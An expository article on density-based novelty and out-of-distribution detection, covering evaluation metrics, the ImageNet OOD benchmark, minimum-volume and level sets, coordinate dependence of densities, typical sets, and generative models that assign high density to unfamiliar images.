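# Density-based novelty detection and minimum-volume sets in deep feature spaces

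## What a novelty detector sees and how it is judged

Novelty detection means deciding whether a new input belongs with data that counts as normal. Banks use it to pick out unusual card payments, manufacturers to find damaged parts, and network operators to spot intrusions. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, trace the first formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the nineteenth century. A newer branch, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, concerns neural networks, which often give confident answers to inputs unrelated to their training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the branch's name to 2017.

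A novelty detector learns from a single sample of n inputs, all drawn from a nominal distribution P that represents normal data. It should flag inputs that come from some other distribution Q, but it has no examples from Q. A spam filter, by contrast, learns from both spam and ordinary mail, so it can look for whatever separates the two. Ruff and colleagues point out that examples of abnormal data are usually missing, and that where a few exist, they seldom cover everything that can go wrong. For example, a factory may have photographs of ten scratched parts when the next faulty part has a missing screw.

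Almost every novelty detector works in two steps. First, a novelty score s gives each input x a number s(x), which is larger for inputs less like the training data. A simple choice is the distance from x to the closest training example. The detector then flags x if s(x) is above a threshold t and accepts it otherwise. The accepted inputs form a region around the normal data. In the classical theory, the ideal region is a minimum-volume set, the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the normal data's distribution P. The threshold is usually calibrated on the scores of m further normal inputs that were not used in fitting. The user can move a badly placed threshold without refitting anything, but no threshold will help if the score ranks foreign inputs below normal ones.

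A novelty detector is judged by how often it flags normal inputs and how often it catches novel ones. We can estimate the first rate by running the detector on fresh normal inputs from P and counting the alarms. The normal sample contains no information about Q, the distribution of novel inputs, so estimating the second rate requires either an assumption about Q or test inputs that somebody chose.

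### Outliers, novelties and out-of-distribution inputs

Outlier detection, novelty detection and OOD detection use much the same tools on different training data.

In outlier detection, the training sample may contain unwanted items. Someone who downloads ten thousand pictures of cats from the web will also get some dogs and cartoons, and will want to remove them before training on the collection. If a fraction η of the sample is unwanted, the sample comes from the mixture (1−η)P + ηQ, and the fitted region has to leave out some of the data it was fitted to. There may be no later test input, since the whole collection is available from the start.

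In novelty detection, the training sample contains no outliers. For example, a manufacturer fits a detector to photographs of parts that have passed inspection, then runs it on every part that leaves the line. scikit-learn's manual page *Novelty and Outlier Detection* distinguishes this from outlier detection, where the training sample is contaminated. It adds that novel inputs can form a dense cluster, because the detector compares them only with the clean training sample. The usual estimators for outlier detection look for outliers where data are sparse, so they would treat a dense cluster as normal.

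OOD detection starts from a network trained on labelled classes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a user uploading a selfie to a food classifier. The network can only output the name of a food, so the system needs a detector to reject the picture. This detector can use the class labels, which a plain novelty detector lacks, but it must not reduce the classifier's accuracy on real food.

Authors differ in how they use the terms "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty". Ruff and colleagues describe a usage in which, if P is the distribution of cats, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because they consider the methods for finding all three essentially the same.

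A disagreement over the word "distribution" matters more in practice. Strictly, an OOD input comes from any distribution Q other than P, so a blurred photograph of a dog is OOD for a network trained on sharp ones. Most research on image classifiers counts only new classes as OOD and would have the detector accept the blurred dog. Yang and colleagues treat this narrower definition as the mainstream one but name exceptions, such as medical imaging, where a cautious system should reject anything that departs from its training data. The choice of definition affects the measured error rates. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) benchmarked some 40 methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*. When they added corrupted and restyled images of the known classes to the normal test data, all current approaches had serious trouble with the mixture.

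### Why detectors work on features

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, is a list of 150,528 numbers. The distance between two such lists depends heavily on brightness, colour and background. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to the other cats in the collection. Shared words are also a poor measure of similar meaning. "The film was good" and "the film was not good" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while two reviews with the same opinion may share almost no words.

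A trained network supplies better coordinates than raw pixels. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous ones, and the last layer turns a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers into one score per class. The layers before the last form a feature map φ, a function that takes an input x to a vector φ(x) of d numbers, called the feature of x. Because the last layer can separate classes only by simple linear rules, training pushes images of the same class towards similar features, and distances between features come to reflect the content of the image. The detector then uses φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) as its sample.

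A detector gives the same score to any two inputs that the network maps to the same feature, however good its statistics. Ruff and colleagues warn that compression in deep feature maps can leave "blind spots" among the possible inputs. The choice of network also matters a great deal. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) reports results for one nearest-neighbour score on the features of twelve image networks. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the detector wrongly accepted 30.1% of OOD images on the best network and 50.0% on the worst.

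Typical values of d range from 512, for the small image network ResNet-18, to 2,048, for the larger ResNet-50. The sample size n varies far more. A factory with a new product may have a few dozen photographs of defect-free parts, while the training set of ImageNet-1K, the standard collection for image classifiers, has about 1.2 million images. But those images are split among 1,000 classes, so each class has roughly 1,200, fewer than the 2,048 numbers in a single ResNet-50 feature.

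### False alarms, detections and two summary figures

The false-alarm rate α is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, so the region it accepts has probability 1−α under P. The detection rate, or power, is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. The invented scores below show how both rates depend on the threshold.

| Inputs | Novelty scores, in ascending order | Flagged at t = 5 | Flagged at t = 4 |
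|---|---|---|---|
| 20 normal | 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.8, 4.4, 6.0 | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) |
| 5 OOD | 2.5, 4.1, 6.5, 7.0, 9.3 | 3 (60%) | 4 (80%) |

At t = 5 the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate 60%. Lowering the threshold to 4 catches one more OOD input and raises one more false alarm. Which setting is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Ruff and colleagues suggest a larger α where a miss is serious, as in medical diagnosis, and a smaller one for monitoring systems that process large volumes of data.

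AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates OOD inputs from normal ones, without using a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one. The 5 OOD inputs and 20 normal inputs in the table form 100 pairs. The OOD input at 2.5 scores higher than 11 normal inputs, the one at 4.1 scores higher than 18, and the other three each score higher than all 20. That makes 89 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A score unrelated to whether an input is OOD would get about 0.5.

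FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. In the table, that threshold is 5 and two of the five OOD inputs fall below it, so FPR@95 is 40%. It equals one minus the detection rate at α = 5%, so lower is better.

FPR@95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and it confuses people because "positive" here means normal. A false positive is therefore a missed OOD input, which most people would call a false negative. Zhang and colleagues instead define OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR@95, read literally, is the share of normal inputs flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the table, that threshold has to catch all five OOD inputs, and it also flags nine of the twenty normal inputs, or 45%. Figures from different papers can be compared only after checking which class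 each paper calls positive.

An alarm is less useful when OOD inputs are rarer, but neither summary reflects this. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector runs at t = 5 with the rates in the table. It will catch about 6 of the 10 and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 84 will be correct.

### The ImageNet protocol

Most recent results on images come from one test procedure, standardised by Zhang and colleagues, which uses ImageNet-1K as normal data. The researcher takes a network trained on ImageNet-1K, computes features for the training images and fits the detector to those features. Of the 50,000 validation images, 45,000 serve as normal test inputs and the other 5,000 are available for tuning. The detector then scores the normal test images and the images of five other collections, which stand in for Q.

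The table describes the five sets. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the older sets and estimated how many actually show an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The last column comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which applied 21 detectors to a strong recent network, EVA02-L, and reported the lowest FPR@95 that any of them reached on each set.

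| OOD set | Contents | Images | Group | Images with an ImageNet object | Lowest FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 980 other classes from the larger ImageNet-21K | 49,000 | near | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| NINCO | 64 classes, every image checked by hand | 5,879 | near | removed by hand | 16.9% |
| iNaturalist | 110 plant species | 10,000 | far | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of surface pattern | 5,640 | far | 25.6% | 21.2% |
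| OpenImage-O | varied photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD | 17,632 | far | 4.9% | 5.8% |

Near-OOD sets resemble the normal data, unlike far-OOD sets. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), a near set differs from the normal data only in its classes, while a far set also differs visibly in image style or domain. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that rule, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD sets by how hard they were to detect. Near sets are therefore harder by construction on ImageNet, but the size of the gap is still informative. With a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way, the best of the scores they tested reached an average AUROC of 78.2% on the near sets and 95.7% on the far ones.

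On EVA02-L the order no longer holds, since Textures is harder than NINCO. This is probably because Textures is contaminated with images of ImageNet classes. A good detector accepts a Textures image of a zebra, for example, because zebra is an ImageNet class, but the benchmark counts this as an error. On SSB-hard, an ideal detector that accepted 95% of all images with an ImageNet object, and nothing else, would have an FPR@95 of about 40%. The best real detector has 33.1%, so some of its apparent success must come from failing to recognise known objects. Differences between detectors on SSB-hard therefore mean little. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid this contamination, so its results are more trustworthy.

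Detectors do much worse on the newest test than on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 images in ImageNet's own validation set that carry an ImageNet label but show something else, such as a fish called a Denison barb labeled "electric ray". These images went through the same collection process as the normal data, so a detector cannot exploit differences in style or source. The lowest FPR@95 on EVA02-L is 65.0%, nearly four times the NINCO figure, and the small number of images adds an uncertainty of less than four percentage points. The new set looks less difficult when measured by AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use. The best AUROC is 84.2%, slightly above the 83.3% on an older set of 50,000 ImageNet-21K images, even though the lowest FPR@95 on that older set is 48.2%.

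All these minimum figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of 21 detectors for each set after seeing the results on that set. A user who has only normal data cannot do this. The choice matters because one detector came first on iNaturalist and SSB-hard, and a different one came first on the other three sets.

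## Minimum-volume sets and density level sets

Many different regions hold 95% of the normal data, and the minimum-volume set is the smallest of them. It usually consists of the points where the density of the normal data is above some level, which is why many novelty scores are density estimates.

We compare the sizes of regions using a reference measure μ, which gives each region C a volume μ(C). Usually μ is ordinary volume, which is length on a line and area in a plane. The mass of C, written P(C), is the probability that a normal input falls in C. A minimum-volume set has the smallest μ(C) of all regions with P(C) ≥ 1−α. Scott and Nowak (2006) give the same definition in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, except that their α is the minimum mass, which is 1−α here.

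The density f is the probability per unit of volume, so P(C) is the integral of f over C. A density level set is the set of points where f is at least a given level λ. Some statisticians call the level set with a stated probability a "highest density region". O'Neill (2022) describes finding such a region as finding the right λ.

The support is the smallest closed set that contains all of P's probability. For a standard normal distribution, the support is the whole line, so a detector that accepted every point in it would never flag anything. Its 95% minimum-volume set runs from −1.96 to 1.96. Ruff and colleagues treat the support as the extreme case α = 0. Tsybakov (1997), in *On Nonparametric Estimation of Density Level Sets*, notes that a level set is sometimes a better target than the support because outliers affect it less.

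### An example with two peaks

Suppose a data line carries −4 volts for a zero and 4 volts for a one, and zeros and ones are equally common. Noise adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 volt, so the readings follow a mixture of two normal distributions. We want to accept 95% of them.

One option is to cut off 2.5% of the readings at each end. This gives the interval from −5.64 to 5.64 volts, which is 11.29 volts long. It accepts a reading of 0 volts, although a working line almost never produces one.

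The 95% minimum-volume set consists of two intervals, from −5.96 to −2.04 and from 2.04 to 5.96 volts. Their total length is 7.84 volts. The density is 0.0292 per volt at all four endpoints, above that value inside the intervals, and below it outside them.

The single interval includes the gap between −2.04 and 2.04, which is 4.08 volts wide and holds 2.5% of the readings. The minimum-volume set replaces this gap with a narrow strip at each outer edge. Together, the strips also hold 2.5% of the readings but are only 0.63 volts wide.

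The 95% guarantee applies to all readings together, so coverage can differ widely between groups. Suppose 80% of the readings are zeros and 20% are ones. The minimum-volume set then runs from −6.22 to −1.78 and from 2.54 to 5.46 volts. It leaves out 5% of all readings, but a detector based on it flags 2.7% of the zeros and 14.3% of the ones. A rare class of images can also be flagged more often than common ones, since it contributes little density even at its own centre.

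### Why level sets have minimum volume

The comparison between the gap and the strips works for any density. Let L be the set where f ≥ λ, with λ > 0, and suppose P(L) = 1−α. Let C be any other region with P(C) ≥ 1−α. Then L∖C is the part of L outside C, and C∖L is the part of C outside L.

1. C has at least as much mass as L. Removing the part they share gives P(L∖C) ≤ P(C∖L).
2. The density is at least λ throughout L∖C, so λμ(L∖C) ≤ P(L∖C).
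3. The density is below λ throughout C∖L, so P(C∖L) ≤ λμ(C∖L).

Together these steps give λμ(L∖C) ≤ λμ(C∖L). Dividing by λ and adding μ(L∩C) to both sides gives μ(L) ≤ μ(C), so no region with enough mass has a smaller volume than L. The inequality in Step 3 is strict unless C∖L has zero volume, so any other region with enough mass and the same volume as L differs from it only by a set of zero volume, such as a few isolated points on a line.

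The converse, that a minimum-volume set is a density level set, needs a condition. Scott and Nowak state in their Lemma 1 that if P has a density f, there is a critical level λ* such that every minimum-volume set contains all points with f > λ* and no points with f < λ*, ignoring sets of zero volume. For the proof, they refer to *Level sets and minimum volume sets of probability density functions*, by Nuñez Garcia, Kutalik and colleagues. The lemma does not determine which points with f = λ* belong to the set. If those points have zero volume, the minimum-volume set is the level set at λ*.

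This follows from an exchange argument. The points with f > λ* have a total mass of at most 1−α. If a region with mass 1−α omits some of them, it must include points with f ≤ λ* to make up the mass. Swapping some of these for an equal mass of the omitted, denser points reduces the volume, so the original region was not minimal. The same reasoning rules out including points with f < λ*.

Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, express the critical level as the α-quantile of f(X), the density at a randomly drawn normal input X. The density falls below this level with probability α. In the voltage example, 5% of readings have a density below 0.0292 per volt. If f is known, finding the set requires only a quantile of a single number, however many dimensions the data have.

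The lemma assumes that P has a density with respect to μ. This assumption fails if, for example, all the data lie on a curve in the plane. The curve has zero area, so every zero-area region that contains it is a minimum-volume set.

### Densities with a flat part

When the density has a plateau at the critical level, the minimum-volume set may not be unique. For example, a density of 0.9 between 0 and 1, 0.05 between 1 and 3, and zero elsewhere has 90% of its mass in the tall part and 10% on the plateau.

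A 95% minimum-volume set must contain the whole tall part and half of the plateau, but it can be any half. The set could be the interval from 0 to 2, or the interval from 0 to 1 together with the interval from 2 to 3, or the interval from 0 to 1 together with a hundred separate slivers of the plateau whose total length is 1. All of these regions have length 2 and mass 95%, but the choice between them affects which inputs count as novel. An input at 2.5 is novel under the first region and normal under the second.

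None of these regions is a level set. If the level is above 0.05 and at most 0.9, the level set is the tall part alone, with mass 90%. If the level is positive and at most 0.05, the level set also includes the whole plateau and has mass 100%. A detector that thresholds the density can therefore have a false-alarm rate of 10% or 0%, but not 5%. It could reach 5% by flagging inputs on the plateau with probability one half, but then it may flag an input on one occasion and accept the same input on another.

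A plateau causes trouble only if the required mass is reached partway through it. At α = 10%, the minimum-volume set in this example is the tall part. To exclude the problem at every α, Clémençon and Thomas assume that f(X) equals any given positive value with probability zero. Polonik (1997), in *Minimum volume sets and generalized quantile processes*, likewise assumes a density without flat parts when discussing how the minimum volume changes with the mass. The condition is mild for smooth densities such as the normal, but estimated densities often violate it, as a histogram does by being flat within every bin.

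### Why one fixes the mass and not the level

If the normal region is defined by choosing λ directly, the value of λ must change with the units of volume. In the voltage example, the critical level is 0.0292 per volt, or 0.0000292 per millivolt. An engineer who switched to millivolts but kept the threshold at 0.0292 would flag every reading, since even the peak density is only 0.0002 per millivolt. The 95% minimum-volume set would contain the same voltages in either unit.

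In general, multiplying μ by a constant c divides the density by c everywhere. It does not change which of two regions is smaller, so it leaves the minimum-volume set alone. With many dimensions the constant can be enormous. Doubling every feature in a 512-dimensional space multiplies all volumes by 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, and no one could guess a sensible density level on such a scale. (A change of coordinates that stretches some parts of the space more than others is a different matter, because it can change the minimum-volume set itself.)

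Scott and Nowak give this as a reason to specify the mass instead of the level. They also consider the case where μ is uniform on a box around the data. Enlarging the box changes the level set at a fixed λ but not the minimum-volume set. Specifying the mass also fixes the false-alarm rate directly.

### Generalised quantiles and excess mass

An ordinary quantile answers the question of how far to go along a line to collect a given share of the probability. Einmahl and Mason (1992), in *Generalized Quantile Processes*, extended the idea to several dimensions by replacing the half-lines with a chosen family of sets. Their generalised quantile function, in the form that Polonik uses, is

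V(p) = the smallest size of any set in the family with mass at least p.

If the family consists of the half-lines (−∞, t] and the size of each is t, then V(p) is the ordinary quantile. If size means volume, V(p) is the volume of the minimum-volume set within the family.

The minimum volume depends on the family of sets allowed. In the voltage example with equally frequent zeros and ones, V(0.95) is 11.29 volts if the family contains only single intervals, and 7.84 volts if it also contains unions of two intervals. Polonik points out that such a difference can be used to test whether a distribution has more than one peak.

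If the family contains the level sets, the slope of V, which is the extra volume needed per unit of extra mass, is 1/λ, where λ is the critical level at mass p. In the voltage example, λ is 0.0292 at 95%, so covering another 1% of the readings adds roughly 0.01/0.0292, or 0.34 volts, to the region's length. The added length grows as the region extends into places where readings are rarer.

Excess mass uses this exchange rate directly. The excess mass of a region C at level λ is

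P(C) − λμ(C),

which is its mass minus a charge of λ for each unit of volume. It equals the integral of f − λ over C. Points where f is above λ increase the integral, points where f is below λ reduce it, and points where f equals λ make no difference. The region with the largest excess mass therefore includes all the points above λ and none of the points below it. The level set at λ satisfies this description. It also has minimum volume for its mass, since a smaller region with the same mass would have a larger excess mass.

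At λ = 0.0292, the two-interval region in the voltage example has an excess mass of 0.95 − 0.0292 × 7.84, or 0.721. The best single interval at that level runs from −5.96 to 5.96 volts and has an excess mass of 0.627. Removing the gap from that interval lowers the mass by 0.025 but reduces the subtracted term, λ times length, by 0.119. Sawitzki, in *The excess mass approach and the analysis of multi-modality*, describes a test for two peaks that compares the excess mass of the best pair of intervals with that of the best single interval, at the level where the difference is largest.

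Tsybakov credits the use of excess mass for estimating level sets to Hartigan (1987), who worked with convex regions in the plane, and to Müller and Sawitzki (1991), in *Excess mass estimates and tests for multimodality*. Polonik (1995), in *Measuring Mass Concentrations and Estimating Density Contour Clusters*, studied it for general families, including balls, ellipsoids and convex sets. The sets that maximise excess mass are level sets of the density, provided the family contains those level sets. One advantage of the method is that it needs no density estimate, because we can replace P(C) with the share of the sample in C and maximise the result over the family.

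One can also fix the volume and look for the region with the most mass. Berthet and Einmahl (2020), in *Cube root weak convergence of empirical estimators of a density level set*, compare this "maximum probability set" with the minimum-volume set and the excess-mass set as estimators of the same convex level set. If P is known and its density has no plateau at the critical level, all three give the same region when the mass, volume and level match.

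### When the smallest region is the best detector

We have not yet assumed anything about the novel inputs, and a small region does not necessarily detect them well. The argument connecting volume to detection has four parts.

1. Normal inputs come from P, which has density f with respect to μ.
2. Anomalies come from μ itself, rescaled so that its total is one. If μ is ordinary volume, this means that anomalies are uniform over some bounded region R that contains the normal data.
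3. The detector may flag at most a share α of normal inputs.
4. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result on hypothesis tests, the highest detection rate under this limit comes from flagging the points with the largest ratio of anomaly density to normal density. The anomaly density is constant across R, so these are the points with the lowest f.

The best detector therefore accepts a level set of f and flags everything outside it. Scott and Nowak describe the minimum-volume set as the acceptance region of the most powerful test of P against μ. We can also see this without the lemma. A detector that accepts a region C inside R misses a share μ(C)/μ(R) of anomalies distributed uniformly over R, so the smallest C misses the fewest.

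The table applies this to the voltage example with equally frequent zeros and ones, assuming that faults produce readings spread evenly between −10 and 10 volts.

| False-alarm rate α | Length of minimum-volume set | Length of single interval | Faults caught by minimum-volume set | Faults caught by single interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.58 V | 10.56 V | 67% | 47% |
| 5% | 7.84 V | 11.29 V | 61% | 44% |
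| 1% | 10.30 V | 12.65 V | 48% | 37% |

Clémençon and Thomas use the same idea to judge novelty scores without any anomalies. Their mass-volume curve plots, for each mass, the volume of the region that a score accepts. A lower curve is better, and the density has the lowest curve at every mass. Any strictly increasing function of the density, such as its logarithm, has the same curve because it ranks inputs in the same order. They compare the plot with a ROC curve in which volume replaces the anomaly distribution. A good mass-volume curve is therefore evidence of good detection only if volume is a reasonable substitute for that distribution.

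The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, because no region is best against every kind of anomaly. If a fault holds the line at exactly 4 volts, the minimum-volume set accepts every faulty reading, so its detection rate is zero, whereas flagging 5% of all readings at random would catch 5% of the faulty ones. If faulty readings instead all fall between 5.65 and 5.95 volts, the minimum-volume set at α = 5% misses all of them, while the longer single interval catches them all.

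Let q be the density of the anomalies. The minimum-volume set remains optimal under the weaker premise that the ratio q/f falls as f rises, because the points with the largest ratio are then still those with the lowest f. This premise holds, for example, if normal inputs follow a normal distribution and anomalies follow a wider one with the same centre. It fails if anomalies cluster where normal inputs are also fairly common.

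Uniform anomalies also become very easy to catch as the number of dimensions grows. Let P be a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions. Its 95% minimum-volume set is a ball that fills only 0.25% of the smallest cube around it. If anomalies are uniform over that cube, flagging every point outside the ball catches 99.75% of them, and using a region inside the cube with twice the volume still catches 99.5%. Real OOD images are much harder to catch, and even the best detector on NINCO missed 16.9% of them. Their features are evidently not uniform over a large region, so the optimality result is little help in detecting them.

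For anomalies with a known density q, the best region contains the points where f/q is largest. This is the minimum-volume set when μ is the anomaly distribution. Choosing ordinary volume as μ is therefore a guess about how anomalies are distributed. Ruff and colleagues observe that authors often leave this guess unstated, and that it is implicit in well-known methods such as kernel density estimation and the one-class support vector machine.

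## Volume and density depend on a reference measure

Density-based detectors treat an input as novel if the normal data have low density there. Density is probability per unit of volume, so this test depends on how we measure volume. If we stretch one part of the space, the same probability spreads over more volume and the density there falls, although the data are the same.

### One set of data in two coordinate systems

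Suppose a server receives requests at random, on average one per second. The gap X between consecutive requests, in seconds, follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, whose density is e^(−x). The density is highest at zero and falls steadily, so the 95% minimum-volume set runs from 0 to 2.996 seconds. A detector based on this set flags long gaps, which might mean a connection has failed.

Now suppose the engineer records Y = (1−e^(−X))^(1/2) instead. Y rises from 0 towards 1 as X grows, and we can recover X from Y, so both contain the same information. The change-of-variables rule gives the density of Y. It divides the old density by the slope of the new coordinate against the old one:

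1. The slope of Y at x is e^(−x)/(2y), where y = (1−e^(−x))^(1/2).
2. Dividing e^(−x) by this slope gives 2y.

The density of Y is therefore 2y between 0 and 1, which is lowest at zero. Its 95% minimum-volume set leaves out values of Y below 0.224, which correspond to gaps shorter than 0.0513 seconds. The detector now flags very short gaps, which might come from a program flooding the server. Gaps longer than 2.996 seconds have Y above 0.975, where the density of Y is highest.

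Both detectors use the exact density, and both flag 5% of normal gaps. Their detection rates depend on how the faults are distributed.

| Distribution of faulty gaps | Caught by flagging X above 2.996 | Caught by flagging X below 0.0513 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in X, from 0 to 10 seconds | 70.0% | 0.5% |
| Uniform in Y, from 0 to 1 | 2.5% | 22.4% |

Each detector is optimal for faults that are uniformly distributed in its own coordinate. Choosing a coordinate and measuring ordinary length in it therefore amounts to choosing the reference measure μ.

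With d coordinates, the rule divides the density at x by the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which is how much the map scales a small volume around x. This factor is constant for any linear map, including a rotation, so only a nonlinear map, such as taking the square root of every feature, can change which inputs a minimum-volume set contains.

### Why a perfect density model is not enough

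Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build a general argument on this dependence.

1. Suppose a detector has the exact density of the normal data. Any failure then has nothing to do with a small sample or a poor model.
2. An input is only one way of recording an underlying object. A photograph can be a grid of pixel values, or any other list of numbers from which we could recover the grid.
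3. Whether the object is anomalous does not depend on how we record it. With unlimited data, a detector should therefore give the same answer under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates.
4. Such a change can reverse which of two inputs has the higher density.
5. A detector that thresholds the density therefore fails the requirement in step 3, even with a perfect model.

Le Lan and Dinh defend step 3 by comparing density-based detection with classification. The ideal rule for finding points outside the unit circle is x² + y² > 1 in Cartesian coordinates and r > 1 in polar coordinates, and the two rules agree on every point. The choice of coordinates can make a classifier easier or harder to learn from limited data. This influence should disappear with enough data in classification, but it remains in density-based detection.

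They also show how much freedom step 4 allows. Under weak conditions, a continuous invertible map can make any distribution uniform on a cube. In the server example, 1−e^(−X) is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere and every region of length 0.95 is a 95% minimum-volume set. More generally, their Proposition 1 shows that for any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is a map after which the density at the image of each point x equals s(x). In one dimension, this map has slope p(x)/s(x), where p is the original density, and dividing p by that slope leaves s. In higher dimensions, changing a single coordinate is enough.

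One of their examples uses pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, with all three colour values between 0 and 10. About one in 1,000 is white, with values between 255 and 256, and about one in 10,000 is dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. Most people would call the white pixels anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over 1,000 times the volume of the white ones, so both colours have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey pixels have a density of about 0.0001, so a density threshold can flag them while accepting the white ones.

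### Choosing coordinates or using a density ratio

One reply to this argument rejects step 3 on the grounds that coordinates need not be arbitrary. If equal distances correspond to equally important differences, density in those coordinates is informative. Le Lan and Dinh themselves say that people rarely design input features to mislead a density-based detector. Because a harmful map exists, we need some reason beyond the density itself to trust pixel values or network features as coordinates, though the map's existence doesn't prove that they are harmful.

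Classification training gives only part of the reason to measure volume in learned feature coordinates rather than in others. A ResNet-50 feature vector has 2,048 entries, which the last layer maps linearly to 1,000 class scores. The vector can therefore move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any class score. A nonlinear stretch along those directions would leave every prediction and the classification loss unchanged, but it could completely reorder the inputs by density.

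Forcing the features into a standard distribution does not solve the problem either. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, for any two points, a continuous invertible map can exchange their densities while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. The map makes the distribution uniform, swaps the two points by rotating a small region around their midpoint, and undoes the first step. The rotation preserves volume, so the uniform distribution stays uniform. Even if the features follow a standard normal distribution, a particular anomaly could therefore be at the centre or in the tail.

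The other reply is to replace the density with the ratio f/q, where f is the density of normal inputs and q is the density of anomalies. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. For example, if faulty gaps are uniform between 0 and 10 seconds, f/q is 10e^(−x) whether we calculate it from X or Y, so a detector based on it flags long gaps in both cases.

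Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) derive the same ratio from Bayes' rule in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The probability that an input is OOD depends on q(x)/f(x) and on how common OOD inputs are, so f(x) alone does not determine it. Le Lan and Dinh accept that a density ratio requires an explicit guess about q. Thresholding f implicitly assumes that q is uniform.

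### The centre of a high-dimensional normal distribution

High-dimensional data create a further problem for the premise that low density means novel, even in fixed coordinates. Let P be a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions, the feature size of the image network ViT-B. Its density at distance r from the centre is proportional to e^(−r²/2). A typical sample has r² close to 768, so the density at the centre is about e³⁸⁴, or 10¹⁶⁷, times the density at a typical sample.

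Yet samples almost never fall near the centre, because the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows in proportion to r⁷⁶⁷, which outweighs the fall in density until r reaches about 27.7. Around 95% of samples have a radius between 26.3 and 29.1.

The 95% minimum-volume set is a ball of radius 28.9, which includes the centre. Suppose OOD inputs come from a normal distribution with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. They lie near radius 22.2, where the density under P is typically about 10⁶⁰ times higher than it is for inputs from P, so the ball accepts practically all of them. A density-based score has an AUROC close to zero, far worse than guessing.

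Cutting a hole of radius 24 out of the centre of the ball removes less than a millionth of P's probability and about 10⁻⁶² of the ball's volume, but the remaining region excludes 99.9% of these OOD inputs. The original ball is still the minimum-volume set, as the theory requires, but its volume advantage over the version with a hole is negligible. The normal data and the volume criterion are therefore almost no help in deciding whether to accept the centre.

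### Typical sets

A typical set consists of inputs whose log-density is close to the average log-density of the distribution. For a batch of N inputs x₁, …, x_N, the condition is

|H + (1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ)| ≤ ε,

where H is minus the average of log p(X), known as the entropy, and ε is a tolerance. With N = 1 and ε = 38.4, the typical set of the 768-dimensional normal distribution is approximately the shell between radii 26.3 and 29.1. It excludes the centre, and a detector based on it catches nearly all the OOD inputs in the example above.

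*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes this kind of test for neural networks that model the distribution of images. The test worked on many pairs of datasets where a plain density threshold fails, but on some pairs its success varied drastically with the network used.

A typicality test still uses only the density, so it cannot detect OOD inputs whose densities are similar to those of normal inputs. A larger batch makes the average more precise, but Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson object in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely OOD.

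Typical sets also depend on coordinates. If we change coordinates so that P is uniform on the unit cube, every point has a log-density of zero, which is also the average, so every point is typical. Li and colleagues add that different notions of typicality can lead to very different detectors, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

### Image models that gave unfamiliar images higher density

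Generative models are networks trained to describe the distribution of their inputs, and several kinds can calculate a density for each input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) cast doubt on these models' apparent suitability for novelty detection by testing them on unfamiliar datasets in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*

Nalisnick and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Glow, a normalizing flow, which is an invertible network that turns an image x into a vector z with a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. The change-of-variables rule gives the log-density of x as the log-density of z plus a volume term. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and another on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). They then measured the density of new images from these two datasets and of images from SVHN (house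 numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher density.

| Training set | Fresh images from the same set | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

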